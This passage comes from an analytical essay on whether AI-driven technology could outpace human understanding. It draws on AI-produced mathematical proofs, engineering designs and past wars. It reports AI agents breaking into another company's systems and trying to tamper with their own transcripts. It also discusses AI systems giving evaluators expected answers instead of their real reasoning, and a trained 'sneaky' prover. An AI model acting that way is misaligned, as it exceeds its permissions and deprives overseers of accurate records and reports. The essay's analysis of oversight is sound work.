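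If the second reading is enough, the opacity premise largely follows from the speed premise. People would fail to understand the technology because it arrived too fast, even if it involved no special kind of invention. Understanding it also wouldn't be enough to save the side that was behind. A sixteenth-century king whose advisers had learned how a nuclear bomb works would still lose to a modern state, because he could not enrich uranium or stop an aircraft.

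### The case for permanent limits

The simplest argument for limits comes from history. People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth, but they could not have recognised many of the twentieth century's best solutions in advance. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the physics that matters. This is a strong reason to expect technology that people don't understand yet, but it isn't evidence of permanent limits, because people eventually learned every one of those solutions.

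Surprises are also more likely in some subjects than in others. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people who found new ways to exploit it have often surprised everyone else. A superintelligence might find reliable methods of persuasion based on facts no psychologist knows. People could presumably learn those facts too, but perhaps only after the methods had worked on them.

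A harder case is a solution that has no explanation. For chess endings with only a few pieces, computers have found the best play by working through every possible position. The winning line can run to fifty moves without any general idea that a grandmaster could put into words. The moves work because the alternatives are worse, and a more intelligent player might be unable to explain them any further. However, exhaustive search is impossible for designing a virus or a machine built atom by atom, because there are too many options. An AI designing either one would need some general idea of where to look. People can often learn general ideas, but this one might be hard to learn if it existed only as billions of numbers inside a neural network.

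Some philosophers have argued that the human mind itself has limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the idea of an electron, but that doesn't make electrons any less real. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It might notice that something needed explaining, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never understand physics. Human minds don't have that particular limit, but they must work by some principles, and nothing guarantees that those principles are adequate for every problem.

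McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness, a question with no obvious military use. He acknowledges a precedent that counts against his view, since the philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond human faculties and now seems to have been wrong. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests, in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, that people may first reach their limits in trying to understand very complex systems such as their own brains. Rees thinks electronic machines may be unable to understand themselves fully either.

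In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks whether people lack some idea as basic as that of a question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no notion of a question, let alone of the answers that physics gives. One reason to think people do lack such an idea is that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given people little more intelligence than they needed to survive in the African savannah and woodland.

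Wolpert also makes a statistical argument, which he admits is crude, that humans probably lack the abilities needed to understand reality fully because every other species lacks them. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next case fits a pattern at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n cases with no exception. With billions of species, that chance is almost 1. But the same calculation 50,000 years ago would have made it almost certain that humans could never learn algebra, since no other species had. The rule works badly for a species that is already unusual in the relevant respect.

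His third argument is about the form of mathematics, which consists entirely of finite strings of symbols. Human language has the same form, and people developed it to talk to one another. Wolpert thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if that form could capture all of reality. But digital computers also work with finite strings of symbols. If parts of reality can't be expressed that way, present kinds of AI can't express them either, and couldn't deliberately design a weapon around them. The argument might apply to a very different future machine. Wolpert does expect humanity's successors, biological or artificial, to be able to conceive of more than people can.

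### The case against permanent limits

The laws of physics restrict every agent, however intelligent. Chemists can be sure that no one will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because they know the rules of chemistry precisely and know how those rules follow from the behaviour of molecules. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people can use physics to rule out some futures even when they can't predict which of the others will happen. Knowing these limits can help a defender. Any machine that cools a room must release the heat somewhere else, so an engineer who couldn't understand an air conditioner designed by a superhuman AI would still know to look for where the heat comes out.

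However, the laws of physics allow for very powerful technology. Converting one gram of matter entirely into energy would release as much energy as about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. People can also be wrong about which limits apply. In 1890 a chemist could have argued from everything then known that no explosive would ever be a million times as powerful as the same weight of existing explosives. Yet the complete fission of uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

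The physicist David Deutsch rejects permanent limits on human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that if people lack speed or memory, computers can provide it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries, because brains and computers can all carry out the same range of computations given enough time and storage. He thinks that saying people lack something no amount of speed or memory could make up for amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, and he guesses that a true AI would be a general explainer like a person.

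The comparison with the supernatural is unfair to McGinn, because the theories he thinks humans can't grasp would be ordinary natural science to a different kind of mind. The argument about computers also has a gap, because carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A person with unlimited paper could work by hand through every step of a program that designs a reactor and learn nothing about reactors. Deutsch does treat explaining as more than computing, and he thinks people gained the full ability to explain in a single jump. But many people can't follow general relativity even after a good explanation, which suggests the ability comes in degrees.

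Still, Deutsch's view is a serious reply to the claim that people could never understand some technologies, because nobody has yet identified a useful technology that people have long tried to understand and demonstrably cannot. But his view doesn't address whether people would understand a technology in time, since it would hold even if understanding took a thousand years of work with pencil and computer.

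In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) defend a more modest optimism. They distinguish between being unable to form an accurate theory of something and having such a theory without grasping it intuitively. For example, nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners and 32 edges. Satellite navigation depends on the curvature of space-time, which engineers can calculate but can't easily imagine. Finding a subject baffling is therefore weak evidence that people can't form an accurate theory of it, a point Vlerick and Boudry had already made against McGinn in *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure*. For technology, lacking a theory is the more serious problem, because people can build and repair things they can't picture.

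To show how easily such predictions fail, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. People came to understand both by writing things down, inventing mathematics, building instruments and dividing the work among many minds. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle found in 2012, but the scientific community does.

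In the Higgs case, some person understands each part of the work. But if AI systems did most of the work on a weapon, people and machines together might understand all of it while no person understood some of the parts. It would be odd to call that human understanding merely because people owned the machines.

Boudry and colleagues expect that if people do reach limits to their understanding, each advance will take more effort than the last, but progress will never become strictly impossible. This makes it less plausible that people would never understand a technology, and more plausible that they would not understand it in time. They could lose a war while still trying to understand something the other side's AI systems had already worked out.

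### Is checking easier than discovering?

People who can't explain an invention might still be able to check that it works. Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*: a sudoku, and a large website, which engineers may take years to write but anyone can try out quickly. If technology in general were this easy to check, people could safely use inventions they could never have made.

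NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems are hard to solve. But NP includes only problems chosen for being easy to check, and other problems are easy to solve but hard to check. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

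A buyer can deal with that difficulty by refusing any program that comes without a proof that it stops. Similarly, a state could refuse any weapon designed by its own AI systems if its engineers couldn't check it. But the state's opponent would have to face whatever weapons were used against it, including ones it couldn't analyse.

Checking works well for a proof because the claim is fully stated, the rules are fixed and the number of steps is finite, even in the very long proofs AI systems now produce. Nothing outside the proof can make it fail. The claim that a device works is much less definite because it covers every condition in which someone might use the device, including conditions nobody has thought of. Thirty factors that can each be present or absent, such as rain, salt or radio jamming, give over a billion (2^30) combinations.

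Even under fixed conditions, finding rare failures takes many trials. After N trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that a device fails less than once in a thousand uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Similarly, a missile that has flown 20 times without failing could still have a failure rate of 14%. An explanation of how the device works greatly reduces the testing needed, because engineers can use it to rule out conditions that don't matter, such as the colour of a missile's paint. Without an explanation, they can't safely leave out any condition. It is therefore much harder to check a device without an explanation than to check a proof without one.

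John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that hidden flaws are common even in household goods. He thinks most things in his house could have been better at little extra cost, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. For many purchases, buyers can't even specify what would make one product the best choice. Wentworth couldn't specify what would make a fridge the best one for him by his own long-term values, so he couldn't check a proof that a particular fridge was the best.

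One of Wentworth's examples is an air conditioner. Portable models with a single hose blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the house through gaps. A second hose avoids this by taking in outdoor air directly. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports his test of one machine both ways. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Paul Christiano, who thinks checking is generally easier than Wentworth thinks it is, had predicted 33 to 43%. The measured increase was only 10% on the low fan setting and 19% on the high one.

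The reason was the choice of measurement. With the machine switched off, the room was still 13°F (7°C) cooler than outdoors, probably because the rooms next door were cooler or because the room itself warmed up slowly. Compared with that control test, the machine on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, close to the twofold improvement Wentworth expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this comparison because he had chosen it after seeing the data. One critic replied that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F (19°C), which was all most people would want from it.

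The test covered one machine, chosen because Wentworth already thought it was badly designed, so it can't show how common such flaws are. It does show how checking can go wrong even when everyone involved understands the physics, because someone has to decide what to measure and what counts as good enough. Official tests have the same problem. *Preregistration*, Wentworth's plan for the experiment, reports that the official efficiency rating gives 80% of its weight to conditions where the indoor and outdoor temperatures differ by only 3°F (1.6°C). People mostly want an air conditioner for much hotter days.

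AI systems could help people check technology by pointing out flaws. Confirming a reported flaw is usually much easier than finding one. For example, an engineer told of a security hole in a program can try to break in through it. An owner could also delegate mainly tasks whose results are easy to check. People could therefore probably catch many faults in technology they don't fully understand. But confirming faults doesn't show that none are left, and in a war the enemy will be looking for the ones that remain.

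### Four grades of understanding in a siege

A military use of the air conditioner shows clearly that people can have some of the four abilities (foreseeing, explaining, checking and countering) without the others. In an invented case, a tenth-century army besieges a fort in a hot summer and waits for the heat to wear the defenders down, but the defenders have air conditioners powered by a petrol generator.

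| Ability | Besiegers who don't know the physics | Besiegers who have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing | They might expect shade, wind or stream water, but not this machine | They could predict refrigerators and freezers as well |
| Explaining | A captured machine looks like a pump that moves fluid in a circle | They can say what each part does |
| Checking | They can feel that the air is cold, but don't know that generator fumes can kill people in a closed room | They know which dangers to test for |
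| Countering | They can smash the machines, block the vents or cut off the fuel, if they can get close enough | They can also puncture the pipe so that the fluid escapes |

Besiegers who can't explain the machine still have several ways to stop it. They could find these by trial and error, such as by blocking one opening after another. Knowing physics would save them some attempts, but it wouldn't help them get closer to the walls. Not understanding the machine slows them down, which may not matter much in a siege that lasts all summer.

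The besiegers' lack of understanding would matter more if the machine were harder to observe. They could see a fuel cart and learn to stop it, but they would have no reason to suspect a radio signal or a germ, and might not realise they were under attack. Trial and error also fails against a weapon that leaves no time for a second attempt. To survive a nuclear bomb, the besiegers would have to move or scatter their camp before the defenders first used it, and only someone who foresaw the weapon could tell them to.

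## Has human understanding kept up with AI's results so far?

AI systems have now produced enough new mathematics and engineering that we can compare their results with how well people later understood them. In mathematics, people can confirm within days that a major result is correct, but explaining it takes longer. Experts needed about a month to explain one famous result, will probably need much longer for the most famous one, and have hardly begun on many of the lesser ones.

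### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers become rarer along the number line. It states that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If it holds, the number of primes below any limit stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Few people had expected one so soon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a forecasting site's estimate a week earlier was still about 2035. Five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050".

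Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that software can check every step. The check took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several separately written programs accepted every step of the proof. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these programs checked 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

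Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof at that point. He wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Neal McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 working years.

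Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, which someone could read at the same speed in five or six weeks. Much of the original was padding. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The length of an AI system's first answer is therefore a poor guide to how hard the answer is to understand.

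By then specialists could also describe the general shape of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides it into one hard estimate and two deductions of a familiar kind:

1. A weighted sum over the primes up to x measures how far they stray from their expected frequency. The proof constructs combinations of such sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds at every point of a window running from Y to Y^(3/2), and such windows occur however far along the number line one looks.
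2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, the combined sum would have to exceed that bound somewhere in a late enough window. It never does, so there is no such zero.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line at ½. With none to the right of the line, there can be none to the left, so they all lie on it.

The first step is the difficult one. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested how long the chains should be. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest version, a whole number that is divisible by a million but smaller than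 a million can only be zero.

Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three AI systems, and had a second draft ready two days after the announcement. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in the traditional language of number theory, but doesn't fully prove any of them. A specialist can follow that derivation but has to trust the computer for the thirteen statements. Two other projects have produced reconstructions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, largely written by AI. Root.cz reports that by the start of December no independent mathematician had fully reviewed them.

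People checked the proof within a day and partly explained it within about ten days. That is much too soon to conclude that they can't explain the rest. Still, the proof may be harder to absorb than earlier AI results. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, said that proof used many ideas people had already toyed with, whereas the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

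The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, also distinguishes checking a proof from explaining it. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that understanding the proof would take time, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will withhold the money until mathematicians understand the proof, because a computer check alone does not satisfy its rules. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so what the computer accepted isn't really a proof. This disagreement is mostly about what "proof" should mean. Mathematicians can now rely on the many published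 results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not anyone can explain why it holds.

### What a computer check leaves to people

OpenAI tested how well people could keep up with many results at once when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. The model worked on about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took about three hours of computing each, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

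About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts without it because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that a computer can establish that a proof proves the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that this is the statement everyone cares about.

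Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone writing this in Lean might specify that a, b and c are "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any supposed proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous, because it has a correct proof that would pass every check.

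Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, and Xena has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. Still, a reader who relied on the words "checked in Lean" for one of those papers would have been misled.

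Even reading the statement of a computer-checked theorem can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem in the code means. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

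Experts can also disagree about the importance of a proof that has passed the computer's checks. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories exist mathematically, including Yang–Mills theory, the basis of modern accounts of the forces inside atomic nuclei. According to company statements quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University physics blog, OpenAI's models wrote the proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. A small group of physicists examined the material for about a month before releasing it. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, points out that their assessment mainly compares the Lean code with the claims in English. It also rejects OpenAI's description of one of the theories as a unified completion of the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles, because that theory has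 no Higgs field. The blog is openly hostile to OpenAI, but a proof checker can't settle this dispute, because it is about what the theorem means for physics.

### How fast specialists can catch up

When specialists concentrate on a single result, they can make good progress toward understanding it within weeks. The best example is the Unique Games conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a machine-written proof of it. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas studied the proof with the help of an OpenAI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By early November, about a month after the release, she had given two whiteboard talks on the proof to other experts and was preparing a two-hour public lecture. Scott Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, thinks she probably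 understands the proof as well as anyone does.

Improving a proof is another good sign of understanding, because it usually requires knowing which parts are essential. In a paper published in October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof found by an internal Anthropic model. The proof shows that two problems can be solved faster than researchers had long assumed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Researchers had assumed that, for large n, the best possible methods take about n² and n³ steps. The paper reached exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The faster 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, even ignoring its overheads. The result matters because researchers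 had based many claims about the difficulty of other problems on the two assumptions.

In both cases, the specialists already knew the field, chose results they thought were worth the effort, and had the complete proof from the start. It also takes time for one expert's understanding to spread to others. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a clearer account of an earlier proof by Alpöge and did all the calculations he needed to convince himself that the result was true. But another mathematician, Abouzaid, told Quanta Magazine that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

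If each of OpenAI's 372 families of results took four specialists a month to understand, about the effort that the Unique Games proof seems to have required, this single release would take roughly 124 years of expert time. Most of the results are surely easier than that, but even a tenth of the effort would come to more than 12 years. The workshops and conferences that OpenAI has promised to fund will help people understand the major results.

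People can check proofs without understanding them. McBurnett, a programmer, downloaded all of OpenAI's formal proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but says he understood none of them. Tao warns that proofs, once scarce, could start arriving faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs.

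Formalising mathematics too quickly could make the problem worse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports using AI to put mathematics into computer-checkable form, but argues that a rushed effort would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Axiom's classification theorem illustrates one risk. If AI systems write the definitions as well as the proofs, and no one reads the definitions, people will have more and more theorems that are certainly correct, but they won't be sure what the theorems mean.

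### STOC's video rule

According to its call for papers, STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to provide a 20 to 30 minute video explaining their work, its context and how it differs from earlier work. All listed authors must be human, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use.

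STOC's committee explained the new policies by saying that AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. The committee thought these people would probably be unable to explain their results or answer basic questions about them, which would defeat one of the purposes of a conference. It also worried about a flood of mediocre papers. The two previous meetings received about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

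The videos alone would take about 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if each video had only one viewer. A video is also an imperfect test, since an author could read out a script written by an AI system. Answers to a live audience's questions would be harder to fake, but only accepted authors would face them. The rules are therefore better evidence that the field expects explanation to lag behind discovery than that it has found a way to prevent this.

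### Engineering designs that nobody drew

Engineers faced a milder version of the problem before the recent advances in mathematics. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024), Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues used AI to design parts of wireless chips. The shape of the metal on such a chip determines how it guides high-frequency signals. Human designers usually start from a familiar, regular shape and adjust it until it performs well enough, which takes a lot of experience.

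The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would behave. The network replaced slow physical simulations, so a search program could check a huge number of patterns for one with the desired properties. The program produced designs in minutes, and many of them looked random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand these shapes, though some work better than conventional ones. Some AI designs fail, and engineers have to catch and correct them.

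The engineers understand the physics. They know the equations that govern the signals, and they can simulate a finished design or build it and measure its performance. But they can't explain why one irregular pattern works better than a similar-looking one, so they can't easily draw the next one by hand. In terms of the four abilities, they could check the designs completely but explain them only in part. A competitor could still copy the pattern from a captured chip without being able to explain it, and the copy would probably work.

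In a project to improve gravitational-wave detectors, explanation came after the results. These instruments split a laser beam, send the parts along arms that can be kilometres long, and recombine them to detect tiny distortions of space. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) let a search algorithm arrange lasers, mirrors and other parts in any way the physics allowed. In simulations, its best designs increased the volume of the universe a detector could observe by up to 50-fold, by letting it see about 3.7 times as far.

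The first layouts looked alien to the physicists and had none of the symmetry that people build into such instruments. Adhikari has said that the team needed months to work out why one of them performed well. The algorithm had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. The team realised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise through a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

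This design was "not understood yet" rather than "beyond understanding", because the necessary idea was already in the literature. The physicists might have needed much longer if the idea had been new to physics as well. They have explained only some of the designs and published dozens of others for colleagues to study. No one has built any of these detectors, so people have checked them only in simulation.

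### Can AI systems teach what they have found?

People might keep up better if AI systems helped them learn. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't explain them. Any chess concepts it has learned exist only as patterns of numbers in that network.

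The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse ones it had considered, and treated each as a possible concept. They discarded most of these, keeping only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of the program using example positions. The concepts they kept also had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people, so that they were likely to be new to a grandmaster.

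Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's answers to positions based on the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. All four did better in the last round than in the first. The answers came without any explanation in words, so the grandmasters had to work out the concepts from the moves.

This is encouraging evidence that some superhuman knowledge can be taught. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The players were also among the best in the world at a game with fixed rules that people have studied for centuries. The researchers had already removed every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so they did not test whether AlphaZero has ideas that no one could be taught.

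Another approach is to train AI systems to produce work that is easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with school-level mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it got more answers right, but its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging the heavily optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

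The researchers then trained a large model together with a small one that judged its solutions. The large model earned a reward for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The small model learned from the sneaky solutions and became harder to fool. As training went on, people also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though they had no direct part in the training.

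When the researchers trained the model to write clearly, its accuracy improved only about half as much as when they rewarded correct answers alone. A company competing with others, or a state in an arms race, might not want to give up that much accuracy. The method also requires knowing the right answers during training, which is possible for school mathematics but not for a new weapon or a new theory of materials. In mathematics beyond the school level, AI systems have since shortened and rewritten their own proofs, as Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis, so they can probably make much of their work clearer when asked.

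### Who reads the code?

Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems. Figures such as Anthropic's for how much approved code AI systems write don't show how carefully anyone read the code before approving it. Reading every line of the growing output would cancel much of the time saved, so teams have good reason to rely on automatic tests and AI reviewers, and to keep human attention for the changes that seem most important.

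Tests work well for code with a clear purpose, such as a sorting program, which is probably fine if it puts a million lists in order. Tests work less well for research code, where a subtle mistake in an experiment can produce a plausible but wrong result that misleads later work. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research themselves, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. They also consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem. A mathematician who stops proving theorems for a few years can go back to the textbooks, but the methods for building an advanced AI system may exist only inside a company and may change several times a year.

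People are also finding it harder to tell what AI systems can do. METR reported in November 2026 that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. It compares AI systems with people partly by timing how long a skilled person takes to do the same tasks. These comparisons cost more as the tasks get longer, and open-ended work is harder to grade because it has no answer key. If AI research keeps accelerating, a careful evaluation could be out of date by the time it is finished.

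Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL made a broader version of this argument in a 2026 paper. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, they describe "operational opacity", in which people can measure an AI system's results but can no longer easily interpret how it produces them, because other AI systems designed and refined it. They also describe "interactional opacity", in which AI systems working together communicate in ways that are efficient for them but that people can't follow. Finally, they worry that AI systems may learn to give the answers evaluators expect instead of their real reasoning.

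Horvitz and West suggest that AI systems that develop other AI systems should also produce explanations of what they changed, and that researchers should encourage forms of communication that people can read. They don't think anyone needs to understand every detail of a model, since even partial understanding can reveal a risk early. They also describe a subtler danger, that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". They are arguing about where current trends could lead and don't measure how much understanding people have already lost. Their argument is plausible because someone who keeps getting good results from a system has less and less reason to check how it works.

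### Why weapons would be harder to understand

Most of these successes come from fields where results are unusually easy to check. A computer can check a proof, and physicists can simulate a detector accurately because they know the equations. Weapons are harder to check, even when their designers cooperate fully.

Alpöge published all 17 million lines, and within days specialists from several countries were checking them, simplifying them and writing guides to them. An enemy would not cooperate like this, so a state trying to understand its new weapon might have only some wreckage, a few radar recordings and its own casualties to study. The state's AI systems could help, as AI systems did with the Riemann proof, but they would have far less to work with.

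AI systems can also act as opponents inside an organisation. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are among the main records people would use to reconstruct what happened. Weaker opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs, which is a further warning that good results in ordinary conditions don't guarantee good results against an adversary.

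Delays in understanding would also matter more in a war. Understanding the Unique Games proof in a month is impressive for mathematics, and the physicists lost little by spending months on the detector's ring, but either delay could outlast the fighting in a war. The delay would probably be shorter for a state's own weapons than for an enemy's, because its engineers would have the full design and could ask their AI systems for a simpler version before anyone used the weapon.

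Finally, mathematicians knew in advance which results deserved their attention. Everyone recognised the Riemann hypothesis, so experts dropped other work to study its proof. A technology explosion could give a defence ministry thousands of new designs and intelligence reports at once, without as clear a sense of which mattered. Even if its analysts could understand any one of them in a month, they might not have looked at the important one by the time the enemy used it.

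## Have technological leads decided past wars?

Forces with a large technological lead have often won battles quickly and with few losses. But they have done best against opponents who were also badly trained, sick, divided or outnumbered, and winning battles has not always given them control of the country. The losers usually had a reasonable understanding of the weapons that beat them, or could have learned enough to resist them without knowing how they worked.

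### The hundred-hour war

The main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the war to illustrate a technology gap of 20 to 30 years. He writes that the coalition won a ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He adds that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery.

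The claim about equal numbers is the weakest. During the war, Pentagon officials repeatedly said that Iraq had 540,000 troops in Kuwait and southern Iraq. Captured logs and interviews with Iraqi officers later indicated that there were no more than 350,000 when the bombing began, according to *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, in the US Defense Department's GulfLINK archive. Six weeks of air attack and desertion then reduced that number. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992) reports a congressional estimate that as few as 183,000 Iraqis faced about 700,000 coalition troops when the ground war began, which would have given the coalition an advantage of almost four to one. In *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), the political scientist John Mueller ranks Iraq's military sixth in the world at best. He thinks most of the missing soldiers had gone home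 on leave before the war and never returned.

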